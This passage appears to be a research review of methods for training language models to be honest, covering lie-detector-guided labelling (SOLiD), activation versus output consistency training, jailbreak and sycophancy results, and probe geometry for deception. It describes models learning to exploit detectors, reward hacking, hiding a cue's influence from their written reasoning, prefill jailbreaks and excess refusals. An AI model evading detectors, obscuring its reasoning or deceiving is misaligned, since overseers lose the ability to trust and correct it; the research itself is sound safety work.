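The untrained model is also a debatable baseline. SOLiD is meant for developers who would train on cheap labels anyway, and those labels reward lying. For them, the relevant baseline is the same training without a detector, in which the labels would favor lies in 73% of comparisons. If such training made a 405B model lie in most of its answers, a final rate of 14% with the detector would be a large improvement. Neither paper reports this control across model sizes, so we don't know how much deception the detector prevents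 at each size.

The reference model is a partial substitute because it shows how often a model deceives just before reinforcement learning. At true positive rates of 0.9 and above, reinforcement learning brought undetected deception below the reference level in the larger Llama models. Hollinsworth and colleagues do not claim this for the smaller ones. The larger models may therefore have gained more from this last stage of training, even though they gained less over the whole process.

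### How much of the trend comes from the detector

Detectors improve with model size on this dataset. Cundy and Gleave measured AUROCs of 0.981, 0.989, 0.993 and 0.995 for Llama models of 1B, 3B, 8B and 70B, and Hollinsworth and colleagues found a similar rise, with every model above 0.98. Better detectors may have made the larger models more honest, but these scores alone don't show that.

The experiment's design leaves little room for that. Each comparison across sizes holds the true positive rate fixed, so a better detector catches the same share of lies with fewer false alarms. In the standard version of SOLiD, a truthful answer receives a reward of 1 whether or not the detector flags it. False alarms therefore leave the training labels unchanged, although they cost the developer money because a trusted labeller has to review them. At a fixed true positive rate, a better detector can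 affect the trained model only by changing which lies it misses.

Hollinsworth and colleagues measured how often a reward model scores a random undetected lie above a random honest answer. At true positive rates of 0.8 and below, this figure rose significantly with model size, so larger reward models gave a stronger incentive to deceive, as Cundy and Gleave had feared. At higher rates it showed no significant trend.

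Something else must have outweighed this, and the likeliest candidate is the reference model. Larger reference models deceived less, and the KL penalty keeps the final model close to its reference. To compare the two influences, Hollinsworth and colleagues fitted a regression in each of 14 experimental settings:

final deception = a + b₁ · (reward model's preference for undetected lies) + b₂ · (reference model's deception)

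All deception rates here are for undetected deception. Both predictors are in standard deviations, so b₁ and b₂ are comparable. Both coefficients were positive in every setting, and in 12 of the 14 settings the data did not show a clear difference between them. In the other two, which used different data to train the detector or a different way of applying it, the reward model's preference was the stronger predictor, and the reference model had no clear effect.

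This supports the explanation but does not establish it. In some settings the regression used as few as five runs, and failing to find a difference in so small a sample is not evidence that the two influences are equal. Model size is also a possible confounder, since it affects both predictors and may affect the outcome in other ways. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge both problems and call the results suggestive. They also propose that larger models learn more from the same number of examples in supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A simpler possibility is that the larger models were more honest to begin with and stayed that way. Varying the amount of training data at each model size would help distinguish these two explanations.

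Hollinsworth and colleagues conclude that oversight with internal probes "can keep pace with model capabilities". The evidence supports only the weaker claim that models up to 405B parameters did not get better at exploiting this procedure when the detector caught nearly all lies. Most of the downward trend probably comes from the models rather than the detector.

In another respect, the design understates the detector's value. A developer who sets a fixed limit on the false positive rate could catch more lies with a larger model's detector, and a higher true positive rate makes the trained model more honest. Comparing model sizes at a fixed false positive rate would capture this benefit.

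A comparison with random checks would also be useful. Half the answers in DolusChat are lies, so a detector that catches most of them sends nearly half of all answers to the trusted labeller. Cundy and Gleave consider what would happen if a developer put the same labelling effort into randomly chosen answers. For 120,000 answers and a true positive rate of 80%, SOLiD needs about 54,600 trusted labels, including those used to train the detector. If a developer assigned that many labels at random, lies would earn an average reward of about 0.6, compared with 1 for telling the truth. Random checks might therefore also have produced honest models.

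The detector has a clearer advantage when lies are rare. If only 10% of answers were lies and the developer used a detector trained on just 300 examples, 18,000 trusted labels would be enough. With the same number of checks on randomly chosen answers, lies would earn an average reward of about 1.5, so training would favour lying. With the detector, the average would be −0.4. These figures follow from the paper's formula. Some of the figures printed in the paper differ, but they lead to the same conclusions. Neither paper trained a model of any size with random checks.

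### Detectors trained on other data

So far the detector's training examples have come from the same dataset as the answers it labels. A developer with no labelled lies for a new task may have to use a detector trained on a different task. To simulate this, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained detectors on two other datasets, MASK and TrueFalseFacts, and applied them to DolusChat. MASK contains about 1,000 examples in which the prompt pressures the model to lie, for instance by making it a company's spokesperson. TrueFalseFacts contains 612 simple statements, half of them false.

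In a summary on the website of their employer, FAR.AI, Hollinsworth and colleagues give these shares of honest answers flagged at a true positive rate of 0.9:

| Detector trained on | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 43% to 67% |
| TrueFalseFacts | 14% | not given |

For every 10,000 honest answers, the trusted labeller would have to review 30 with the original Llama detector and at least 4,300 with the MASK detector on Qwen, enough to eliminate most of the savings.

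The borrowed detectors kept undetected deception about as low as the original ones did, especially in larger models and at high true positive rates. This is only limited reassurance, because the comparison is again between detectors that catch the same share of DolusChat lies, and false alarms do not change the labels. A developer would also need labelled lies from the new task to know what share a detector catches there. Without them, the developer might believe that a detector catches 99% of lies when it actually catches 70%, a rate at which the 8B model became highly deceptive.

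Parameter count does not explain the gap between Llama and Qwen. At matched sizes, the two families had nearly identical AUROCs on DolusChat and broadly similar deception rates after training. High accuracy on familiar data is evidently a poor guide to how a detector will do on other data. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to improve the detectors by adding an exchange before reading the activations. In it, the user asks whether the model responded truthfully, and the model says yes. This greatly improved the TrueFalseFacts detector on Llama but made detectors somewhat worse on Qwen.

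The source of the text also affects the detector's accuracy. Frontier models wrote the DolusChat answers, so Hollinsworth and colleagues also had the 8B and 70B Llama models write their own truthful and deceptive versions. A detector trained on the frontier models' text did badly on this on-policy data. In the 8B model, at high true positive rates, it flagged more than half of the honest answers. Training the detector on on-policy data as well mostly solved the problem. At 70B, for true positive rates up to 0.9, its false positive rate stayed about as low as in the original set-up.

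The opposite mismatch, in which the detector was trained on the model's own text and then labelled the frontier models' text, raised false positives much more at 70B than at 8B. With so few sizes it is hard to say why, but larger models' detectors evidently do not always handle unfamiliar text better.

To get enough deceptive answers for the on-policy data, Hollinsworth and colleagues usually had to instruct the model to deceive, but it also produced some without instruction. The detector separated the instructed lies from honest answers almost perfectly but flagged only 9% of the spontaneous ones at 8B and 2% at 70B. This is partly because the spontaneous lies were subtle. Some disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did, so it is doubtful that they should be labelled deceptive. Still, a high AUROC on a test set made up mostly of instructed lies hides the detector's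 failure to catch spontaneous ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving report a related contrast in *Did you lie?*, where detectors improved with capability on models prompted to lie, but activation-based ones became much less accurate on models trained to lie.

### Training without trusted labellers

The trusted labeller is the most expensive part of SOLiD. Cundy and Gleave proposed a variant, SOLiD-Defer, which gives every flagged answer a reward of −1. For 60,000 pairs, a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, this saves 48,600 trusted labels. The developer still needs labelled lies to train the detector.

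In this variant, false alarms do change the labels. A truthful answer that the detector wrongly flags gets the same reward as a flagged lie, so the choice between the two is random. In Cundy and Gleave's preliminary runs, one model trained at a true positive rate of 95% lied much more than the others. They suggested that the false alarms had given the reward model extra information about the detector.

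Hollinsworth and colleagues did not find this problem. At true positive rates of 0.9 and above, both versions of SOLiD had roughly 10% to 20% undetected deception in the 8B and 70B Llama models. Similar results are expected when the detector raises few false alarms, because the two versions then produce almost the same labels. But the variant also matched the standard version with a detector trained on MASK, even though that detector flagged about half of the honest answers in the 8B model at a true positive rate of 0.99.

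By a rough calculation that treats flags on the two answers as independent, lies would win about 31% of comparisons in that case. The standard version reaches the same share at a true positive rate of just under 0.7, where the 8B model became mostly deceptive. The number of winning lies evidently matters less than whether they share a feature the reward model can learn. It can learn the detector's weaknesses from lies that win because they weren't flagged, but it learns little from lies that win by coin toss. Hollinsworth and colleagues instead suggest that plainly honest answers still receive higher rewards on average than ambiguous ones, though they did not test this. In their summary, they more cautiously warn that enough false alarms could make the variant worse than the standard version.

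This evidence doesn't show that the detector has to read activations. Every lie in DolusChat contradicts or conceals something in the prompt, so a monitor that compares the answer with the prompt can find it. In the summary, Hollinsworth and colleagues say they expect monitors that read only the text to outperform probes on this dataset, but they didn't run such a monitor in the pipeline at any model size.

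## Training activations compared with training outputs, from 2B models to Gemini 2.5 Flash

Training on activations takes more engineering than ordinary fine-tuning on text, so developers need a reason to prefer it. In 2025, Irpan and colleagues compared the two methods by training four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a frontier model at the time, to resist misleading prompts. They trained each model once with a loss on activations and once with a loss on outputs. Training on outputs stopped more jailbreaks in all five models, by a larger margin in the three newer ones. On sycophancy, the two methods were about equal in the Gemma models, but only training on outputs had a measurable effect in Flash.

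These tests measure jailbreaking and sycophancy, not deception. A jailbroken model may give harmful instructions that are accurate, and a sycophantic model may adopt a user's wrong answer without concealing a right one. Irpan and colleagues also switched off Flash's thinking, the reasoning it can write before it answers, and they claim no scaling law for either method. Their study is still useful here because they trained the same models with both methods at several sizes. The closest comparison for deception is between the two versions of the self-other overlap study, and it covers only a 7B model.

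### How the two methods work

Both methods start from a pair of prompts. The clean prompt is a plain question or request. The wrapped prompt adds a cue that should not change the model's response, such as a remark that the user likes answer A, or a role-play story around a request for a drug recipe. If the model behaves well on the clean prompt, its own behaviour there can serve as the training target, so nobody has to write example answers.

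*Bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT), which Irpan and colleagues took from earlier work by Chua and others, applies this idea to outputs. The model answers the clean prompt, and fine-tuning then makes the same answer y more likely after the wrapped prompt:

loss = −log P(y | wrapped prompt)

*Activation consistency training* (ACT), their own method, compares residual-stream activations instead:

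loss = average over layers and tokens of ‖h(wrapped prompt) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²

h₀ stands for the model's activations before training, which stay fixed as the target. The loss covers every layer but only the prompt tokens, so ACT never trains on a response.

Because the wrapped prompt is longer than the clean one, Irpan and colleagues had to choose which tokens to compare. They used only the longest suffix the two prompts share, since training on all positions made the models' behaviour diverge. This suffix can contain the whole question if the cue comes first, but it may be little more than the marker that closes the prompt if a jailbreak adds words after the request. They acknowledge that this makes ACT less effective against such jailbreaks, though it still reduced them.

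### The test that motivated ACT

Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues tried activation patching on Gemma 2 2B. They recorded the model's activations on a clean prompt, then wrote them over its activations on the wrapped prompt, at every layer and every prompt position. The patched model avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% for the unpatched model. Patching layer 20 alone gave 65%.

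Patching simulates a model with an ACT loss of zero, so 86% is a rough ceiling for ACT in this model. ACT training reached 64%, about 40% of the way from the starting point to the ceiling. Part of the shortfall may arise because ACT was applied only to matching text, while patching also covered the other positions.

The paper reports this patching test only for its smallest model. The test would be worth repeating on the newer models, where ACT did badly against jailbreaks. If patching also failed there, clean activations would not be enough to produce good behaviour in those models. If it worked, the problem would lie in training the model to reproduce those activations.

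### Jailbreaks

For training, Irpan and colleagues kept harmful requests that a model refused in the clean version but answered in a wrapped one. This left between 830 and 1,330 examples per model. They then tested on 1,068 jailbreak prompts built from ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests, and counted how often the model complied:

| ClearHarm attack success | Before | After ACT | After BCT | Relative reduction, ACT | Relative reduction, BCT |
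|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4% | 16.9% | 2.1% | 69% | 96% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3% | 13.5% | 3.5% | 81% | 95% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8% | 72.4% | 33.7% | 18% | 62% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 56.3% | 11.0% | 26% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8% | 52.2% | 2.9% | 23% | 96% |

Within each Gemma generation, ACT removed a larger share of successful attacks in the larger model. In Gemma 3, however, the odds ratio is 0.33 for the 4B model and 0.40 for the 27B model, so by that measure the smaller model benefited slightly more.

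The gap between generations is much wider. The two 27B models started from similar attack rates, but ACT removed 81% of successful attacks in Gemma 2 and only 26% in Gemma 3. Parameter count can't explain this difference, and general capability doesn't explain it well either. Gemma 2 27B scored 77% before training on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and Gemma 3 4B scored 66%, but ACT worked far better on Gemma 2 27B. Something else about how Google designed or trained Gemma 3 probably matters more, and the experiments don't identify it.

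Each figure comes from a single training run, the one that scored best on separate validation data among several with different learning rates. The published confidence intervals reflect the choice of test prompts, not the variation between training runs. Repeating the training could therefore eliminate a difference like 18% against 26%, but is much less likely to eliminate one like 81% against 26%.

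The second test, 2,040 human-labelled jailbreak attempts from a benchmark called WildguardTest, agrees only in part:

| WildguardTest attack success | Before | After ACT | After BCT | Relative reduction, ACT | Relative reduction, BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 39.2% | 21.9% | 16.8% | 44% | 57% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 44.4% | 24.6% | 17.4% | 45% | 61% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 51.4% | 43.2% | 20.3% | 16% | 61% |
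| Gemma 3 27B | 55.5% | 38.7% | 18.4% | 30% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.2% | 24.0% | 8.4% | 49% | 82% |

Model size made almost no difference to ACT's effect in Gemma 2 here, though it did in Gemma 3. The two 27B models were closer than before, at 45% and 30%. Flash, where ACT had done poorly on ClearHarm, showed the largest reduction of the five models, which is evidence against the claim that ACT becomes less effective in stronger models.

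The results of the two tests are more consistent on how ACT compares with BCT. On ClearHarm, attack success after ACT was 10 to 15 points higher than after BCT in the Gemma 2 models, and 39 to 49 points higher in the other three. On WildguardTest, it was 5 to 7 points higher in the Gemma 2 models and 16 to 23 points higher in the others. Training on activations was therefore less effective against jailbreaks than training on outputs in all of these models, and the gap was larger in the newer ones.

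Irpan and colleagues also trained Flash with both losses at once. Average attack success over the two tests was 6.6%, compared with 5.7% for BCT alone, so adding ACT did not help. They suspect that the gradient from BCT overwhelmed the gradient from ACT, which had a much smaller weight in the combined loss.

### The price in refused requests

A model can resist every jailbreak by refusing everything. To check for this, Irpan and colleagues used 191 harmless prompts from two test sets that resemble harmful ones. The averages over the two sets are:

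| Harmless requests answered | Before | After ACT | After BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 82.5% | 81.6% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 83.9% | 85.4% | 81.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 93.8% | 94.8% | 89.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 95.1% | 97.1% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.8% | 88.3% | 75.5% |

With so few prompts, changes of a few points mean little, but the 18-point loss that BCT caused in Flash is a real effect. The best argument for ACT is that it made the models somewhat safer with little or no loss of usefulness, possibly because it taught them a narrower idea of which prompts are dangerous.

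ACT does not necessarily offer the better trade-off. Some BCT runs on Flash refused fewer harmless requests but had a smaller safety gain, and the selection rule excluded them. Irpan and colleagues also expect that adding examples of harmless requests to the training data would fix most of the excess refusals. They have no comparable remedy for ACT, which did not lower attack rates much in Flash at any setting they tried.

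### Sycophancy

For sycophancy they took MMLU questions, had the user suggest a wrong answer, and counted how often the model chose it:

| User's wrong answer chosen | Before | After ACT | After BCT | Relative reduction, ACT | Relative reduction, BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 51.1% | 36.0% | 38.3% | 30% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 29.6% | 17.6% | 20.0% | 41% | 32% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 37.9% | 26.7% | 26.0% | 30% | 31% |
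| Gemma 3 27B | 32.2% | 19.9% | 20.5% | 38% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.0% | 13.3% | 10.8% | 5% | 23% |

On sycophancy, the larger Gemma model again gained more from ACT in relative terms. The model generation hardly mattered, although Gemma 3 had been resistant to ACT on jailbreaks.

Irpan and colleagues conclude that the two methods do equally well on sycophancy. That is a fair summary of the Gemma results, but it overstates how well ACT worked on Flash, where its effect was within the margin of error. Flash's accuracy on the unmodified questions also fell after ACT, from 90.3% to 87.8%, so ACT left Flash slightly worse than no training on their combined score of accuracy and resistance to sycophancy. BCT removed nearly a quarter of Flash's sycophancy with a smaller loss of accuracy, so there was still room to reduce it.

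Two other output-training methods did not share BCT's success. DPO, which here trained the model to prefer its answer to the clean prompt over its answer to the wrapped one, increased how often Flash chose the wrong suggestion from 14% to 27%. Fine-tuning on old answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo increased it to 19% and cut accuracy to 66%.

### A later comparison that favours activations

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) complicates the case against ACT. It tested both methods on five models, including the same two sizes of Gemma 3, and ACT did much better on suggested answers. The paper measured how much more often a model chose the wrong answer when the user suggested it than when nobody did, which subtracts the mistakes the model would have made anyway. It also used a set of questions from Anthropic on subjects such as politics and philosophy,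 in which 50% agreement with the user would mean no sycophancy.

| Model | Extra wrong answers when suggested: before / ACT / BCT | Agreement on Anthropic's questions: before / ACT / BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.6 / 2.1 / 41.8 points | 90.4% / 76.0% / 88.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.7 / 0.6 / 17.7 points | 91.7% / 81.0% / 46.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 25.2 / 1.5 / 13.3 points | 87.8% / 74.4% / 86.5% |
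| Qwen3 8B | 30.9 / 1.1 / 33.1 points | 87.7% / 79.1% / 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3 / 0.2 / 12.1 points | 93.9% / 88.0% / 92.6% |

ACT nearly eliminated the effect of suggested answers at every size, leaving too little variation to show a trend with scale. BCT barely changed Gemma 3 4B's behaviour, although it had reduced the same model's sycophancy by 31% in the earlier study. The most likely reason is weak training. Irpan and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each method and model, while Gautam and colleagues gave every method one pass over 4,000 prompts with small LoRA adapters. A BCT run that hardly changes the behaviour it trains on is a poor basis for judging the method. Whatever went wrong with BCT does not affect the ACT result, which is far better than any ACT result from 2025.

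Anthropic's questions differ more from the training prompts, so they test transfer better. On these questions, ACT removed 36% of the agreement above 50% in Gemma 3 4B and 26% in Gemma 3 27B. It removed 35% in Qwen3 4B and 23% in Qwen3 8B. The larger model gained less in both families, the reverse of the earlier trend within Gemma. Neither difference is much more than two standard errors, by a rough calculation that again ignores variation between training runs. BCT's drop to 46% in Gemma 3 27B is the largest change on this test, but nothing similar happened in the other four models.

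Gautam and colleagues report average jailbreak scores for ACT but say elsewhere that they did not evaluate it on jailbreaks, so those scores are unusable. A related objective, which matches the model's attention weights instead of its residual stream, had a similar effect at both sizes of Gemma 3, cutting ClearHarm attack success from 51% to 23% in the 4B model and from 49% to 24% in the 27B model. The same objective raised attack success from 6% to 27% in Qwen3 4B, which had refused almost all of these attacks before training.

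Experiments with prefill attacks show a limit of training on activations that is unrelated to model size. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "Sure, here is". A transformer processes text from left to right, so these words cannot affect its activations on the preceding prompt. Clean and wrapped activations on the prompt are therefore identical, and the ACT loss gives no useful signal. Before training, these attacks raised compliance by 36 points in Gemma 3 27B and 52 points in Llama 3.1 8B. BCT reduced both increases to zero, but after ACT the increase was 80 points in Gemma and 50 in Llama.

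The result was similar when a user rejected Gemma 3 27B's answers 20 times in a row. By the last turn, 62% of the untrained model's responses to everyday requests showed strong signs of distress. BCT reduced this to 0%, while ACT raised it to 90%. Gautam and colleagues argue that the behaviour builds up over the whole conversation, so no clean prompt produces activations that correspond to staying calm. Deception could build up in the same way. An agent that hides a mistake after hours of work is responding to everything it has done so far, and it is hard to say what the clean version of that prompt would be.

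### When the clean behaviour is already bad

Both methods train the model to copy whatever it does on the clean prompt. This is harmless if the model is honest on that prompt and a sycophantic cue makes it dishonest, but if the model deceives without any such cue, the methods copy the deception.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this on models of 7B to 20B parameters that they had deliberately trained to misbehave. They then applied ACT or BCT and measured the change in the rate of bad behaviour:

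| Behaviour trained in beforehand | Change after ACT | Change after BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | −55.2 points | −48.5 points |
| Broad misbehaviour learned from narrow bad advice | −17.2 points | −17.5 points |
| Reliance on a misleading correlation | +9.5 points | −13.2 points |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 points | +10.0 points |

Africa and Mani attribute the rise in sycophancy, which seems to contradict the earlier results, to the fact that their models were already sycophantic on many clean prompts, so training passed the sycophancy on. More generally, they propose that consistency training suppresses behaviour that breaks down easily when the prompt changes and strengthens behaviour that is coherent and stable. They did not test scheming, meaning covert deception in pursuit of a goal, but they expect it to be the stable kind. If they are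 right, neither method would remove it, and a more capable model that schemed more coherently might be harder to correct.

That last step is speculation about size, because they ran ACT and BCT only on the 7B to 20B models. At 70B they tried other consistency methods, which select or revise the model's own answers, with one run per setting. The effects sometimes changed direction, and reward hacking increased. Averaged over the 8B and 70B Llama models, consistency training increased sycophancy by about 20 points in the base versions and left it unchanged in the instruction-tuned versions. As with the two generations of Gemma, a model's training history may matter more than its size.

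### Influence that the model stops mentioning

BCT also has a side effect that bears more directly on honesty. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B to ignore cues towards wrong answers. On questions where a cue still changed the answer, the models mentioned the cue much less often after BCT. The researchers call this *obfuscation*, because the model's written reasoning no longer reveals the cue's influence. The target answers come from clean prompts and therefore never mention a cue, so BCT penalises the model for mentioning one.

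Chance alone does not explain why GPT-OSS 20B mentioned the cue less often after BCT. Models sometimes change their answers by chance, and Imran and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not separate these switches from those the cue caused. If BCT removed most of the cue's real influence, chance would account for more of the remaining switches, and in those there would be no influence to report. But in GPT-OSS 20B, BCT did not reduce switching on average over the types of cue left out of training, and mentions of the cue still fell.

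They propose to train only on how often the model follows the cue. For each question the model writes 128 answers with the cue and 128 without it, and each answer with the cue receives the reward

r = −(p − p₀)(T − p)

T is 1 if the answer follows the cue and 0 otherwise, p is the share of answers that follow the cue when it is present, and p₀ is the share that give the same answer without it. If p is 40% and p₀ is 5%, following the cue earns −0.21 and ignoring it earns +0.14. The reward depends only on the final answer, so the model can still mention the cue without penalty. Training with this reward reduced switching on new types of cue at least as much as BCT did. The models mostly kept mentioning the cue, although GPT-OSS did so less often on the type used in training. The method needed only 64 training questions, compared with about 2,000 for BCT, but used far more computation on each.

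Imran and colleagues did not run ACT, but they expect it to cause obfuscation too, since it also pushes the model to process the prompt as if the cue were absent. ACT might instead weaken both the cue's influence and the model's mentions of it, because both depend on information about the cue reaching the later tokens. Researchers could test this by counting mentions of the cue after ACT in Gemma 3 4B and 27B, the two models that both research groups have already trained with ACT.

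## Whether larger models represent deception along one direction or many

Self-other overlap training and activation consistency training compare whole activation vectors, so they act on every direction in which two vectors differ. A probe penalty acts only on the direction given by the probe's weights, w. A model trained with this penalty can reduce its activations' component along w and leave the rest unchanged. If other directions also carry information about deception, later layers can still use it and the model can keep lying. If larger models spread this information over more directions, a single-probe penalty may work less well in them.

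Detector-guided labelling has a related weakness, because a detector that uses the direction for one kind of lie may miss lies of another kind, which the cheap labeller then rewards.

### A signal in one direction or a hundred

Suppose honest and deceptive activations form two Gaussian clouds with the same spread in every direction, and d is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. The best linear probe then has

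AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. A distance of four standard deviations gives an AUROC of 0.998. If the centres differ along only one direction, deleting that direction lowers the AUROC to 0.5.

Now suppose 100 perpendicular directions share the difference equally. Squared distances add up, so each direction contributes 0.4 standard deviations (100 × 0.4² = 4²). Deleting one of them changes almost nothing:

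| Directions deleted | Distance left | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.998 |
| 1 | 3.98 | 0.998 |
| 50 | 2.83 | 0.977 |
| 90 | 1.26 | 0.814 |
| 99 | 0.40 | 0.611 |

If honest and deceptive examples differ slightly along each of 100 directions, a loss aimed at one direction would leave nearly the whole signal in place. However, the 100 differences add up to a single vector between the centres of the two groups, and deleting the component along that vector would remove the whole signal. Any one set of honest and deceptive examples has such a vector, but a probe fitted to limited data may point away from it, and other kinds of deception may have a different one.

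Early research looked for a single direction for truth. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, recounts that Burns and colleagues extracted knowledge from activations without labels, using logical consistency between contrasting pairs of answers. Marks and Tegmark then found that true and false statements separate linearly in sufficiently large models. According to Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Bürger and colleagues later found that a direction learned only from affirmative statements mixes two directions, a general one for truth and another that depends on whether the statement contains a negation. Adding negated statements to the training data separates the two.

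### Counting directions in Qwen 2.5

*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) studied six models from the Qwen 2.5 family. Four were instruction-tuned, with 1.5B, 3B, 7B and 14B parameters, and two were 1.5B and 7B versions that DeepSeek had trained for reasoning. Each model wrote short persuasive arguments for assigned answers to multiple-choice questions on subjects such as marketing and nutrition. An argument counted as deceptive if the assigned answer was wrong.

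Linear probes detected these arguments with roughly chance accuracy at 1.5B and 70% to 80% accuracy in the non-reasoning 7B and 14B models. Boxo and colleagues report over 90% accuracy for reasoning models, but this figure comes only from the 7B version.

Part of the increase may be due to the larger model doing the task better. An evaluator classified 66.5% of the 1.5B model's responses as deceptive, compared with 79.2% for the 14B model. But mislabelling alone can't explain chance accuracy at 1.5B, because even if a third of the arguments labelled deceptive were actually honest, a perfect detector would still agree with about 83% of all labels. A small model may also be unable to identify the correct answer, and its activations may then look the same whichever answer it defends. The experiment did not test whether each model could identify the correct answers.

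To count directions, Boxo and colleagues used *iterative null-space projection*. They trained a probe, deleted its direction from every activation vector, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. Each round replaces h with

h′ = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w

so that the old probe has nothing left to read. It took about 20 rounds in Qwen 3B and nearly 100 in Qwen 14B and the 7B reasoning model.

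Larger models have wider residual streams, with 2,048 numbers in Qwen 3B, 3,584 at 7B and 5,120 at 14B. A wider stream can raise the count even if the signal lies along a single line, so a higher count does not by itself show that larger models spread deception over more directions. Suppose the centres are again four standard deviations apart, and a researcher estimates the line between them from 500 honest and 500 deceptive examples. Each extra dimension adds noise to the estimate, so deleting the estimated line removes only part of the true one. An ideal probe could still reach an AUROC of 0.95 on what remains at the width of Qwen 3B, and 0.98 at the width of Qwen 14B. The wider model would need more rounds, although both have exactly one direction for deception.

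Width is probably not the whole explanation, because the 7B reasoning model took about as many rounds as the 14B model with only 70% of its width. But the 7B model also started with the highest accuracy, and a stronger signal takes more rounds to erase. The number of rounds therefore depends on the strength of the signal, its spread and the width of the model. Boxo and colleagues did not control for width, though they name it as a key factor in how well the probes work.

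It would help to reduce every model's activations to the same number of dimensions before counting, and to count directions for an unrelated property, such as the argument's subject. If that count also rose from 20 to 100, the increase in deception directions would be weak evidence of anything specific to deception.

Finding several usable directions is not unusual in itself. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) applied the same procedure to true and false statements in Llama 3.3 70B and extracted five perpendicular directions, each of which classified statements well across all the types of truth they tested. They also found that the activations varied mainly along fewer than 100 of the residual stream's 8,192 dimensions, so the stream's width may overstate how many dimensions a model uses.

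### Principal components in Gemma 3

Kumar found no steady increase in the number of dimensions needed in Gemma 3 models of 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B parameters. The experiments used three datasets, each with 1,000 honest and 1,000 deceptive responses:

- *False answers:* factual questions that the model answered once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to answer falsely.
- *Role-play:* conversations in which the model plays a character who has to deceive someone.
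- *Belief contradiction:* responses that contradict what the model appears to believe, based on an existing benchmark.

Kumar also planned a dataset on sandbagging (deliberately failing a test), but up to 2,000 attempts per model produced at most one usable example.

When training and test examples came from the same dataset, linear probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 at every model size. On false answers, the AUROC ranged from 0.998 to 1.000. These scores are too close to the maximum to show whether deception becomes easier to detect in larger models.

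To study the geometry, Kumar used *principal components*. The first component is the direction along which activations vary most, the second is the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Probes that could use only the first k components gave these AUROCs on false answers:

| Components used | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.609 | 0.661 | 0.804 | 0.672 |
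| 3 | 0.816 | 0.963 | 0.845 | 0.819 |
| 5 | 0.908 | 0.981 | 0.938 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.977 | 0.994 | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 50 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.999 |

One principal component was never enough, while five gave an AUROC above 0.9 in every model. These results don't rule out a single deception direction, although Kumar takes them as decisive evidence against one. The full linear probe is itself a single direction, and it separated the classes almost perfectly. Principal components are computed without the labels, so the first one may mostly reflect the topic or length of a response. The table shows only that deception isn't the largest source of variation in the activations.

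The table also shows no tendency for larger models to need more components. The 1B model needed 20 components to reach 0.99, the 4B model 10, the 12B model 50 and the 27B model 5 (Kumar tested 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 50).

Kumar's other argument for a distributed signal relies on a permutation test. This flips the signs of a random selection of the differences between paired deceptive and honest activations, and checks whether any component of the original differences stands out from the flipped data. None did at any model size, and Kumar concludes that deception consists of many individually weak features. But even a strong shared direction would fail this test. Flipping a vector's sign changes neither its length nor the line it lies on, so the flipped data vary about as much along every line as the original data. If the analysis first subtracts the average difference, as is usual, it also removes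 the direction that the deceptive examples have in common.

### Transfer between kinds of deception

Whether several kinds of deception share a direction matters more for training, because a developer can't collect examples of every kind. Kumar tested each probe on the two datasets it wasn't trained on:

| Trained on → tested on | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers → role-play | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
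| False answers → belief contradiction | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Role-play → false answers | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Role-play → belief contradiction | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Belief contradiction → false answers | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Belief contradiction → role-play | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

Probes transferred poorly between datasets at every model size. Because the best layer differs between datasets, Kumar retrained the probes for the two larger models at the layer that worked best for the target dataset. This did not help, and average AUROC remained 0.336 below in-domain performance at 12B and 0.425 below at 27B. Kumar concludes that different kinds of deception occupy increasingly separate regions in larger models.

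The evidence for an increase is thin. It comes from comparing two sizes in one model family, and the averages in the table rise slightly from 1B to 12B, then fall at 27B. Kumar's figures are also inconsistent. The averages before retraining should match the table, but Kumar reports 0.711 at 12B and 0.602 at 27B.

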